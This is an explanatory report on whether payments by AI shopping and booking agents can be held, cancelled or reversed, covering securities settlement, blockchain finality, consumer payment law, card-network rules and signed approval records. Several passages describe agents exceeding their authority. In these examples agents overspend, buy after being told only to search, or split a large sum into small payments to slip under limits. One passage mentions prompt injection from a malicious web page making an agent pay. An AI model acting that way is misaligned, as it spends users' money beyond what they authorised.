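The move to T+1 settlement brought the deadline for affirming a trade forward from 11:30 am on the day after the trade to 9 pm on the trade date, according to A-Team Insight's *New DTCC Report Recommends Best Practices to Achieve T+1 Settlement Success*. For a trade made at the 4 pm close, this cut the time to check it from 19.5 hours to five.

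DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) compares the last month of the old settlement cycle with a recent month. A trade "fails" when the shares or money do not arrive by the settlement date. NSCC is the clearing house, and DTC is the depository that records who holds the shares.

| Measure | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 pm on the trade date | 88.39% | 94.80% |
| NSCC fail rate | 2.00% | 2.14% |
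| DTC fail rate | 2.83% | 3.01% |

Both fail rates rose slightly, but by far less than firms had feared. Reuters' *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement* (2024) reported that the industry had expected fails to rise from 2.9% to 4.1%. On the first big test day the rate was 1.90%, compared with 1.92% on the last Friday of the old cycle.

Firms had spent months speeding up affirmation. In January 2024, they affirmed only 73% of trades by the 9 pm deadline. Managers and custodians who affirmed trades themselves, without automatic matching, improved from 51% that month to 84% at the end of May, according to Markets Media. They still lagged in April 2026, when 80% of trades that only a custodian could affirm met the deadline, compared with 97% of automatically matched trades.

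I think these figures are good evidence that firms can repair mismatched records in much less time than they used to have, but weak evidence about mistaken orders. If an agent buys the wrong company's shares, they arrive on time as reliably as the right ones would have, so the error doesn't show up in the fail rate. Data on cancelled confirmations, which the SEC now requires matching services to report every year, would be more informative, although firms cancel for many reasons besides error.

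Shortening settlement by a day probably made little difference to an investor whose agent bought the wrong shares, because the delay had never given the investor a right to cancel.

### Europe and same-day settlement

The EU and the UK both plan to move from two-day to one-day settlement on 11 October 2027. The change would remove most of the mismatch that US commenters complained about, but it would leave the same shortened evening for checks.

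Same-day settlement, or T+0, is harder. If firms settled each trade immediately, they would have to fund it individually instead of offsetting it against others. DTCC reports a netting rate of 98.65% for April 2026, at which $100 billion of trades would leave about $1.35 billion to settle. The American Securities Association, which represents brokers, also argued for keeping some delay. Its chief executive said in Global Trading's *SEC Sets Challenging T+1 Implementation Date* that the delay lets brokers see their own and their clients' capital positions clearly, and so makes markets less vulnerable.

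Tokenized shares, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, are the most likely route to faster settlement. In December 2025 SEC staff cleared the way for DTC to offer a tokenization service, which it planned to launch in the second half of 2026. The New York Stock Exchange announced in January 2026 that it was developing a platform for tokenized securities with immediate settlement. Immediate settlement would leave no time to compare records after the trade, so firms would have to compare them before sending the order. Investors who trade on exchanges would not lose a right to cancel, because they don't have one now.

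### Cancelling a trade at an absurd price

US exchanges can cancel some trades as "clearly erroneous" if their prices were far from the market. The deadline is usually measured in minutes and has almost nothing to do with the settlement cycle.

Exchanges had broad discretion over which erroneous trades to cancel until the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They then adopted more objective thresholds for cancelling trades. In 2013 they also began using price bands, which prevent a stock from trading too far from its recent price.

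The bands have since replaced most reviews. Under the Nasdaq rule change in the Federal Register (2022), a trade inside the bands during market hours stands, with few exceptions. Nasdaq argued that blocking a bad trade could protect investors better than cancelling it afterwards. It kept reviews for trades before and after market hours, when the bands do not operate, and for a few daytime cases such as:

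- securities that the bands don't cover, such as warrants
- trades that a technical fault allowed outside the bands
- trades based on a badly wrong reference price after a stock split or new issue.

FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* gives the price thresholds that the US brokers' self-regulator uses for trades made away from exchanges. FINRA normally measures how far the disputed trade's price is from that of the last sale before it.

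| Last sale price | Market hours, if the bands don't cover the security | Outside market hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

Different thresholds apply when an error affects many stocks at once. If 20 or more stocks trade wildly within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, partly because other traders need to know quickly which trades will stand.

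Suppose the agent buys shares at 6 pm, when the last sale was at $40. A price of $45 is 12.5% higher, which exceeds the 10% threshold, but a price of $43 does not. On Nasdaq, the investor's broker would ordinarily have 30 minutes to ask for a review. An official may consider requests made within 60 minutes if the price is extreme, for instance if it differs from the last sale by more than three times the threshold (here, a price above $52).

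The test does not depend on what the investor meant to buy. An agent that buys the wrong company at the market price has no claim, and neither does one that buys 1,000 shares instead of 100 without moving the price much. An older Nasdaq guide warned that asserting a mistake might not be enough to cancel a trade. When Knight Capital's faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012, the firm had to keep most of the trades, even though settlement was three business days away.

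Settlement sets the deadline for cancelling trades in one unusual case. FINRA can cancel several days of trades if everyone relied on the same fundamentally wrong information about a share issue, but it cannot cancel trades that have reached their settlement date. If traders misread a stock split on Monday and Tuesday and an official acts on Tuesday evening, Monday's trades can no longer be cancelled under T+1, though they could have been under the two-day cycle. The shorter cycle therefore removed some protection, but only against errors shared by the whole market.

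#### Selling the shares again

If an agent buys shares in the wrong company, the practical remedy is to sell them, which is a compensating action. This can be cheap for a widely traded stock. Suppose the agent bought 1,000 shares at $40. If the investor notices within minutes and sells at $39.95, the mistake costs $50 plus any fees. If the investor notices the next day, after a 5% fall, it costs $2,000 plus any fees. The price could also rise, but the investor never chose to take that risk.

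In a liquid market, an investor can sell unwanted shares to any of thousands of buyers at close to the last price, whereas the hotel may be the only possible buyer of an unwanted room. Quick detection then matters more than slow settlement, because the investor carries the price risk until the sale. Selling works badly as a remedy when the shares are thinly traded or the order is so large that selling it pushes the price down.

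### Waiting for a blockchain payment to become final

A blockchain payment starts when the sender's wallet signs an instruction and broadcasts it to the network. The network then adds it to a block, a batch of transactions linked to earlier batches. Direct payments usually count as complete at this point, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents pay one another on blockchains. A service checks that the payment is in a block and then supplies what the agent bought.

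The network can replace recent blocks with a competing version of the ledger, so a transaction included in a block may not yet be final. The recipient may wait until the block is less likely to be replaced.

#### Bitcoin

A Bitcoin payment never becomes absolutely final. Miners add a block about every ten minutes, and each new block makes the earlier ones harder to replace. The block that contains a payment is its first confirmation, and the next block is its second.

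Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing Bitcoin calculates the chance that a dishonest payer could reverse a payment. The payer would secretly build another version of the ledger in which the money never went to the recipient, and publish it if it caught up with the honest version.

In Nakamoto's model, an attacker who controls 10% of the mining power has a 20.5% chance of reversing a payment if the recipient waits for one confirmation. The model counts drawing level with the honest chain as success, so the attack fails only if the attacker finds no blocks while honest miners find the confirming block, and never catches up afterward. The attacker finds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, blocks on average in that time, so the chance of finding none is 89.5%. An attacker who is one block behind has a 1/9 chance of ever catching up, which leaves an 88.9% chance of never catching up. Multiplying 89.5%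 by 88.9% gives a 79.5% chance that the attack fails.

For *z* confirmations and an attacker with share *q* of the mining power, where *p* = 1 − *q* and λ = *zq*/*p*, the chance of success is:

P = 1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to *z*) [λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!] × [1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*)]

| Confirmations | Average wait | Attacker with 10% | Attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 20.5% | 62.8% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 5.1% | 44.6% |
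| 6 | 1 hour | 0.024% | 13.2% |

Waiting for six confirmations became a common rule of thumb. The table shows that the rule's safety depends heavily on the attacker's share. The model leaves out the cost of mounting the attack, which would far exceed the price of a $400 hotel room.

#### Ethereum

Ethereum has a definite rule for when a payment becomes final. Its validators, who lock up the network's currency as a deposit, vote on checkpoints in the ledger. A new checkpoint comes every 6.4 minutes, after 32 block slots of 12 seconds each. A checkpoint needs votes representing two-thirds of the deposits, and it normally becomes final once the next checkpoint also gets enough votes. A payment usually becomes final in roughly 13 to 19 minutes, or two to three checkpoint periods.

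Reversing a finalized checkpoint on Ethereum would require validators holding at least a third of the deposits to break the voting rules, and the network could destroy their deposits as a penalty. Otherwise, users could undo a settled transfer only through an extraordinary agreement to change the software, as happened after the 2016 theft from The DAO.

#### Why the wait doesn't help the sender

Both waits protect the recipient from a rewritten ledger, but they don't protect a sender who paid by mistake. If an agent sends $400 to the wrong address, six confirmations only make the payment harder to reverse.

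Even an accidental rewrite of the blockchain would rarely reverse a payment. The signed payment remains valid, so miners or validators will normally include it in the new version too. To get the money back, the sender would have to sign a conflicting payment and get it accepted instead.

A sender can sometimes cancel a blockchain payment before it is included in a block. On Bitcoin, the sender can offer a higher fee for a replacement transaction that returns the money to their own wallet. Ethereum wallets allow something similar by reusing the original transaction's sequence number. The sender may have only seconds on Ethereum, or around ten minutes on Bitcoin, and the network can still include the original first. A monitoring program might cancel the payment in time, but a traveller who notices the mistake in a confirmation email almost certainly won't.

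### Delays and reversals that people add on purpose

#### Timelocks

A timelock makes a transaction wait before it can execute. The simplest kind only stops anyone from spending certain coins before a set date, with no way to cancel. A timelock with a cancel function works as a true hold, because the transaction can be stopped during the wait.

An agent's blockchain wallet could use a smart contract to delay payments. If the agent queues a $400 transfer, for example, the contract could hold it for 24 hours. The owner could cancel for any reason during that time, after which the contract would allow the payment to go through.

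Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that check each transaction against rules written by the owner, which can cover payment size, payment frequency and total spending so far. An owner could therefore delay only large or unusual payments. A cumulative limit matters because an agent could otherwise split $4,000 into ten payments that each look harmless.

The biggest objection to delaying on-chain payments is that a seller waiting to be paid won't supply anything in the meantime, and a hotel may not keep the room. If an agent is buying data at a fraction of a cent per request, a day's wait would make the purchase useless. The delay also fails to protect the owner if the owner ignores the alert or the agent can shorten the delay. Escrow contracts try to solve the seller's problem by locking the money where the seller can see it.

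#### Withdrawal windows on rollups

A rollup is a faster network that processes transactions separately and posts the results to a main blockchain such as Ethereum. An optimistic rollup assumes the posted results are correct unless someone proves otherwise. On the largest optimistic rollups, withdrawals to Ethereum through the standard route take about a week so that anyone has time to challenge a false result.

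During the week-long wait, a challenger has to show that the rollup processed a transaction incorrectly. If an agent asked for a withdrawal to the wrong address, the rollup processed it correctly, so a challenge can't reverse the mistake. Payments between two users on the same rollup don't have this wait. Users who are leaving can also avoid most of it by paying an intermediary to advance the money on Ethereum.

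#### Frozen stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can often intervene after a transfer that the underlying blockchain cannot reverse. Circle can block an address from moving USDC, and Tether can do the same for USDT. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when a lawful order demands it.

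Freezing stops the recipient from spending the money but doesn't by itself return it. Issuers mostly use the power for sanctions, theft and court orders, so they would be unlikely to help with a $400 payment for the wrong weekend. A thief can also exchange the stablecoin for a token that nobody can freeze, perhaps within minutes. An issuer can much more easily undo its own mistake if the tokens haven't left its control, as Paxos did in 2025 when it destroyed tokens it had created in error.

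Many blockchain users object to companies having the power to freeze money, because a company that can freeze a thief's money can also freeze an innocent person's, by mistake or under political pressure. Card issuers have similar power over their customers, but consumer law gives those customers a dispute procedure.

#### Reversible tokens

Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed a more formal procedure in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022). Their tokens would remain open to dispute for a fixed period after each transfer. A victim would submit evidence and a deposit to a panel of judges, who could freeze the disputed tokens while both sides made their case. If the recipient had already passed the tokens on, the contract would trace them through the later transfers and freeze them in the accounts that received them. The judges would then return the tokens to the victim or release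 them.

The proposal is meant for theft. Judges could in principle also accept honest mistakes as grounds for reversal, but a hotel that had supplied the room would have the same defence as in a card dispute.

Tracing also creates a problem when a thief spends stolen tokens at a shop and the contract freezes them in the shop's wallet. Either the shop loses the payment for goods it has already handed over, or the victim loses the claim to the tokens. Shops and exchanges could protect themselves by refusing reversible tokens until the dispute period ended, but an instant payment would then take days. The system would also need judges whom users trusted and attackers couldn't bribe.

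Circle has considered a milder version. Its president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the company was examining whether transactions could be reversible, and acknowledged that this was in tension with its wish for final settlement. The newspaper described a layer of agreed counter-payments, similar to card refunds, on top of transfers that would stay final. That could make it easier for a hotel to give a refund, but the traveller would still need the hotel to agree.

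## Whether an agent's mistake is a legal ground for reversal

In the United States, someone who gives an AI agent the means to pay is usually responsible for what it buys, even if the agent ignores their instructions. Most long reversal windows cover only unauthorized payments or something the merchant did wrong, so they seldom help with an agent's own mistake. The user often has a better claim against the merchant, under its returns policy, or against the company that provides the agent.

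### US bank accounts and debit cards

Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer narrowly in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. Someone other than the consumer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

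Under the official commentary, a consumer is "fully liable" when someone they authorized, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds that authority. If a parent lends a daughter a debit card for $30 of groceries and she spends $300, the bank owes the parent nothing. The same seems to apply if an AI agent overspends instead of the daughter. The law firm Goodwin reads the rule this way in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* and considers the question between users and their banks "largely settled".

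Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues at another law firm, Fenwick, disagree. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, they regard it as unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorization, and what follows if the agent violates its instructions. One reason for doubt is that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A court could decide that the company behind the agent is the person who received the credentials, and the exclusion would then apply. Or it could treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, like a web browser, which would mean that the consumer started the transfer. The user loses on both readings, so Goodwin's prediction looks safer.

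A user who finds one bad purchase and notifies the bank that day should not be liable for any later ones. Deleting the agent's app or telling the agent to stop may not be enough, because the rule requires notice to the bank.

A consumer should have a claim if a criminal steals card details from an agent and uses them, because a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The claim is weaker if hidden instructions on a malicious web page cause the agent itself to pay (prompt injection). The bank can then rely on the exclusion, because the agent started the transfer with credentials that the user gave it.

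Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A, which covers commercial payment orders as well as wires, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company that lets its agent pass the bank's security checks has therefore accepted most of the risk.

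### US credit cards

Regulation Z has a broader test of authority, under which use of a card is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card. A shopper who saves a card in a shop's account and connects an agent to that account has probably given the shop good reason to believe that the agent is allowed to use the card.

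The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* treats a relative who overspends much as Regulation E does. The cardholder is liable unless they had already told the issuer that the relative could no longer use the card. Under the commentary, state law determines whether authority existed.

If the agent had no authority at all, the cardholder's liability for the unauthorized use is normally limited to $50, and the issuer cannot charge the cardholder anything for an online order placed with only the card number. A cardholder who disputes an agent's authority may therefore owe either the full price or nothing.

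Besides the billing-error procedure, Regulation Z lets credit cardholders raise a claim they have against a merchant against the card issuer instead, subject to limits, if the merchant won't resolve it. This right doesn't make the merchant responsible for an agent's mistake, because state law still decides whether the claim against the merchant is valid.

Goodwin nevertheless thinks credit cards give users more room to back out of a purchase, because they can dispute goods that they did not accept. It also expects some users who just dislike an agent's choice to claim that they did not accept the goods or that delivery failed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. A user may therefore recover money on a credit card even when the legal claim is weak.

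### UK and EU law

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive behind them, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Without that consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day, and the payer has up to 13 months to report the problem. A record that somebody used the right credentials does not by itself prove consent.

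These rules have no direct equivalent of the US exclusion for people the consumer gave credentials to. A user could argue that agreeing to spend £200 is not agreeing to spend £202. The bank could reply that the agent consented on the user's behalf, or that the user was grossly negligent in sharing a password with the agent, which can disqualify the user from a refund.

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a discussion the law firm sponsored in June. Some participants thought existing UK rules could handle a consumer's agent with a clearly defined task. Starting a payment for someone else is a regulated service, so the agent's operator must be regulated or work through a firm that is. Others pointed out that the law has no recognised way to delegate payment authority to software, since the law of agency applies to agents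 that are legal persons.

Sales law is more useful than payment law for reversing many purchases. UK and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent or the user made the mistake. The right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates, so it would not help a traveller whose agent booked the wrong weekend.

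### Four mistakes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one medium shirt for less than $30. The table covers cases where the user gave the agent the means to pay and the shop did what it promised.

| Mistake | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a large | No claim | No claim | Cancel within 14 days |
| The agent places two orders | No claim | Probably no claim | Cancel one within 14 days |
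| The agent pays $45 | No claim | Probably no claim | Cancel, or argue lack of consent |
| The user asked only for a search, and the agent buys the shirt | Probably no claim | Possible claim that the agent had no authority | Cancel, or argue lack of consent |

#### Wrong size

A US buyer whose agent orders the wrong item depends on the shop's returns policy. But if the shop sent a large and the order confirmation shows that the agent ordered a medium, a buyer who paid by credit card can dispute the charge as an ordinary billing error.

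#### Paying twice

As with the duplicate hotel booking, the user has good grounds for a card dispute if the shop took two payments for one order. Those grounds don't apply if the agent placed two orders and the shop sent two shirts, because each payment matches a sale.

#### Overspending

Spending above a stated limit is the easiest of the four mistakes to prove, but proof does not help much against a US bank because the commentary on both federal rules leaves the user liable in exactly this situation. A numerical limit is more useful in a claim against the agent's provider.

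Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. They suggested that merchants would have to decide how far to let agents exceed their instructions and which agents to admit. A merchant that can see the limit could refuse the sale, which would protect the user better than a later dispute.

#### A purchase nobody requested

Under US law, the user has the best case for reversal when the agent had no authority to buy, especially if the purchase was on a credit card. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes an agent that buys a shirt after the user asked it to find one but not to buy it. The user can argue that the agent never had authority to purchase anything, but the shop can answer that the order came through the user's account with a valid access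 token, which is data showing that the user had granted access.

If an agent pays by debit card after the user told it not to buy, the instruction may not matter, because Regulation E's exclusion depends on whether the user gave the agent the means of access. The user has a stronger argument if they never gave the agent any payment details and it found a card saved in their browser.

The user should also send the shirt back, because wearing it would make it harder to claim that the payment was unauthorized. A transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E only if the consumer receives no benefit from it, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) sets the same condition for unauthorized card use.

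#### Claims against the agent's provider

Goodwin thinks the main legal risk is disputes between users and the platforms that provide agents. Federal payment rules don't settle those disputes, so courts would apply general principles of contract and agency law. The result would depend on what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The provider could answer that the passenger never mentioned connection times. Neither position is unreasonable, and few people would go to court over one ticket.

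### What the card networks have added

Visa requires a company that lets users buy through AI agents to register with the network. According to Goodwin, the company must also verify and authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match the limits the user set, and keep detailed records of each transaction.

These duties may prevent mistakes, but they don't create a new ground for reversing a payment. An agent platform that enforces a $30 limit should block the $45 shirt before anyone pays. If the control fails, the cardholder still has to use Visa's ordinary dispute process, and Chargeflow reported that Visa's October 2026 rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions.

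Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance on agent payments. Goodwin says the two networks have similar aims: to slow adoption, make users define precisely what they delegate, and keep transactions secure. A platform that follows these rules will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

#### The American Express guarantee

Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had worked out how to handle a purchase in which only the agent made an error. He said the company would back both the cardholder and the merchant if the agent was registered and had shared the customer's intent.

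American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something the company will offer "in the future", with full terms to follow. The outline terms require that:

- American Express issued the card, and it is a US credit card
- the agent is registered and uses the company's developer kit
- American Express has received from the agent a purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated
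- the purchase departs from that intent
- the cardholder has first started a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express's cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may not apply if nobody can check the request objectively, and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of subjective wording. The company can change the terms at any time.

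This guarantee could cover the traveller's mistaken $400 booking, even at a non-refundable rate, if the approved intent gave the correct dates. A request for "a really nice hotel in Lisbon" would be much harder to enforce. The terms therefore suit agents with narrow, precise tasks and protect users least when the task depends on the agent's taste.

The guarantee is also hard to apply to a purchase that nobody requested, because American Express requires an authenticated purchase intent and a user who asked only for a search never approved one. The company plans to prevent such purchases by letting verified agents buy only after the cardholder explicitly approves an intent.

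American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it both issues the covered cards and runs the network. On Visa, separate banks represent the cardholder and the merchant, and someone would have to decide which bank or agent company pays for an error that neither bank made.

### Signed records of what the user approved

Google leads the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for payments by agents. AP2 records the user's approval in "mandates", digital statements that the user signs with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the statement is unchanged.

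According to Klungness and colleagues, mandates record the user's initial instructions, with their limits, and the final approval of a particular purchase. For the Lisbon trip, the first record might specify two nights from 12 June at no more than $450. The second would give the hotel, dates and price. If the agent booked a room for 19 June under the first record alone, anyone could see that it had departed from its instructions.

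That evidence would support a claim against the agent's provider or under the American Express guarantee. It might be of little help in a claim against a US bank, because it proves that the agent exceeded its authority, and the user is normally liable for that.

A mandate could affect the merchant more. Apparent authority depends on what the merchant had reason to believe. A hotel that received a signed limit of $450 and then charged $4,000 would struggle to argue that the agent seemed entitled to spend that much. The limit would weaken the hotel's case only if it reached the hotel before the sale. Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have not yet tested such mandates.

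#### When the record defeats the claim

The same signature can hurt the user. Someone has to turn an ordinary request into exact terms before the user can sign them. Suppose the traveller asks for "the weekend after the conference", the agent enters the wrong dates, and the traveller approves the summary without reading it closely. The traveller could say that the agent misunderstood if there were no mandate, but the signed mandate gives the hotel proof that the traveller approved those dates.

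Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable thought that a well-defined mandate would settle many questions about liability, but doubted that consumers would always understand what they were signing. Open-ended conversations with agents would make consent less clear, while limiting consumers to a fixed menu of instructions would make the agents less useful. The participants largely dismissed the idea that disclosure is adequate protection, because people don't meaningfully read it.

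A record can also omit the condition that matters. A mandate for Goodwin's flight might list the destination, date and maximum price. The ticket would match all three and still be useless because it leaves the passenger one hour to change planes.

Luitel shows how accurate records can fail to settle a dispute. The shop has a record of the order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the charge to that instruction. The user may have given the agent general access weeks earlier, so its access token still works at checkout.

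To fix this, Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task. The systems involved would check the task's limits before each action and keep records that show whether they have been altered. For a user who wants to avoid the mistake, the check matters more than the records because it can stop the purchase before any money moves.

#### Evidence for merchants

On 25 November 2026 the e-commerce platform Shopify announced that it was giving its merchants more evidence for chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). The evidence may expose false claims that an order was unauthorized. Some honest users may also lose disputes they would previously have won because the merchant couldn't show what happened.

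In May, the dispute company Chargebacks911 argued that most merchants could not prove what an agent was told or what it inferred (press release in The Green Sheet, *Chargebacks911 warns AI agents are creating new era of dispute risk*, 2026). The company benefits from this warning because it sells systems for collecting such evidence, but Luitel found the same gap in the shirt example.

### The dispute over who should pay

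Large US banks have used their contracts to make customers bear the risk of agents' mistakes. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 make customers responsible for mistakes by outside agents they give access to their accounts. JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

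Citi's version treats everything an authorized outside agent does as the customer's own act and makes the customer responsible for losses from a hacked agent, according to a Korean report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임*. The part about hacking may be hard to enforce for consumer accounts, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. If a thief's transfer is unauthorized under the statute, a bank's terms cannot make it authorized. For an agent's ordinary mistake, the terms mostly restate a risk the customer probably already bore.

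Some banks also want to keep outside agents away from accounts. In October, Citi did not let agents log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, though customers could share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America was limiting access until it could establish who was liable, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) adds that banks had told regulators agents might move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Banks therefore have both a commercial and a safety reason to restrict agents.

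Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at JPMorgan, told Payments Dive that it was unclear who should fix a purchase that an agent made without being asked. "The rules here are not fully formed yet," he said.

Merchants, by contrast, may supply exactly what an agent ordered and still lose the payment in a card dispute. Goodwin says large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the agent platform, but smaller ones may not have the bargaining power. It advises merchants to show their refund terms to the user before the agent completes the purchase. That would help the traveller notice a non-refundable rate, but every extra approval makes using an agent less convenient.

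#### The case for charging the agent's provider

At a November 2026 conference panel held by The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

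That difference in information is a good argument for the attorney's position. The provider receives the instruction, controls the software and can add a spending limit or a confirmation step, while the bank and the shop see only an ordinary purchase. The provider is therefore best placed to prevent the mistake, and making it pay would give it a reason to do so.

The argument is weaker if the user gave a vague instruction or approved the wrong details, since the provider may have had no way to know about the mistake. It also works only if there is a provider that can pay, and someone running open-source agent software on their own computer may have no company to claim against. If providers had to cover every disappointing purchase, they would probably charge more or restrict what their agents could buy.

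The Clifford Chance participants were also concerned that if regulators can reach only financial firms, those firms may end up paying for mistakes made by unregulated technology companies. They found it easier to say who is responsible when a large merchant runs the shopping agent on its own site, because the merchant would be responsible for it. For business users, they expected contracts to settle most questions of responsibility.

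One participant suggested that agents should have a duty to act in the consumer's best interests. This duty might help if a merchant's agent pushed an expensive product, but it would not by itself determine who pays for an honest mistake. The group expected litigation soon, including over agents that run up large costs while legitimately pursuing a user's goal.

### Laws written for agents

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would cover agents that act for users under limited and revocable authority. It would generally require these agents to keep real-time records, and would direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final outcome across different companies' systems. Better records could help decide a dispute,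 but the user would still need a legal right to the money.

US regulators have begun with existing law. New York's financial regulator said in June that it was working out how its consumer protections should apply to purchases by agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether banks' new terms unfairly shift losses to customers.

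The UK Treasury has signalled that its planned reform of payments regulation will address agents, and the roundtable participants also expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority.

The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Its preparatory work focused on manipulative website design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Parliament and member states would have to agree on any proposal before it became law, so European users still depend on the existing rules on consent and the 14-day right to cancel.

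## A model of when a delay catches a mistake

How quickly someone notices a mistake matters as much as how long the payment waits. The small model below illustrates this with assumed round numbers, except where a source is named.

### Detection, grounds and recovery

Suppose an agent's mistake costs the payer an amount L. The model needs three more quantities:

- F(t) is the share of mistakes that someone has noticed by time t.
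- g is the probability that the payer has a valid ground for getting the money back.
- r(t) is the probability that the money is still recoverable at time t.

The average saving per mistake from a window of length W is:

S = L × g × ∫ r(t) dF(t), from t = 0 to t = W

For each moment in the window, the integral multiplies the share of mistakes discovered at that moment by the chance of still recovering the money, then adds up the results.

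During a hold the money has not left, so r stays at 1. If the payer can cancel for any reason, g is also 1, and the saving is L × F(W). After payment, r falls as the recipient spends or moves the money, and g depends on the rules of the payment rail.

The simplest assumption about detection is that an unnoticed mistake has the same chance of being noticed in each hour. The probability that it has been noticed by time t then follows an exponential curve, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average time to notice.

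| Window | Noticed in time by a person (7 days on average) | Noticed in time by an automatic check (10 minutes on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 24 hours | 13.3% | Almost all |
| 7 days | 63.2% | Almost all |
| 60 days | 99.98% | Almost all |

A one-hour hold gives the automatic check time to catch nearly every mistake, but the person will catch almost none. A 60-day window gives both enough time, but a window that long is usually a right of reversal, so the saving also depends on g and r. If only one mistake in ten is a valid ground for reversal, the person recovers at most 10% of the money, less than the 13.3% that a 24-hour hold with free cancellation would save.

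Money can become unrecoverable before anyone detects the mistake. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Brazil's instant payment system. It assumes, based on a central bank case, that accounts receiving stolen money typically pass it on after about three minutes. If the chance of recovery halves every three minutes, an automatic check that takes ten minutes on average gets back about 30% of the money, however long the reversal window stays open. A person who takes seven days on average gets back about 0.04%. In the wrong-weekend booking, an honest hotel will still be there after 60 days, so the main obstacle is the low value of g.

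### How long people take to notice

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured real detection times for card fraud, from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of the card. Investigators and cardholders together caught only 1% of cases within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days. An exponential curve with an average of 2.8 days comes close to all three figures. People may take longer to notice an agent's mistakes, because banks search for fraud but not for errors such as a hotel booked for the wrong weekend.

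The average time to notice a mistake can be long even when many people notice quickly. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that 35% of fraud victims decide to report after a median of 20 minutes, and the rest after a median of 120 hours. If the times in each group follow an exponential curve, the average across both groups is 4.7 days, and a one-hour hold catches 31% of cases. A single exponential curve with the same average would put that figure at 0.9%. A short hold could therefore help users who read their confirmations immediately, and a prominent alert might get more users to do so.

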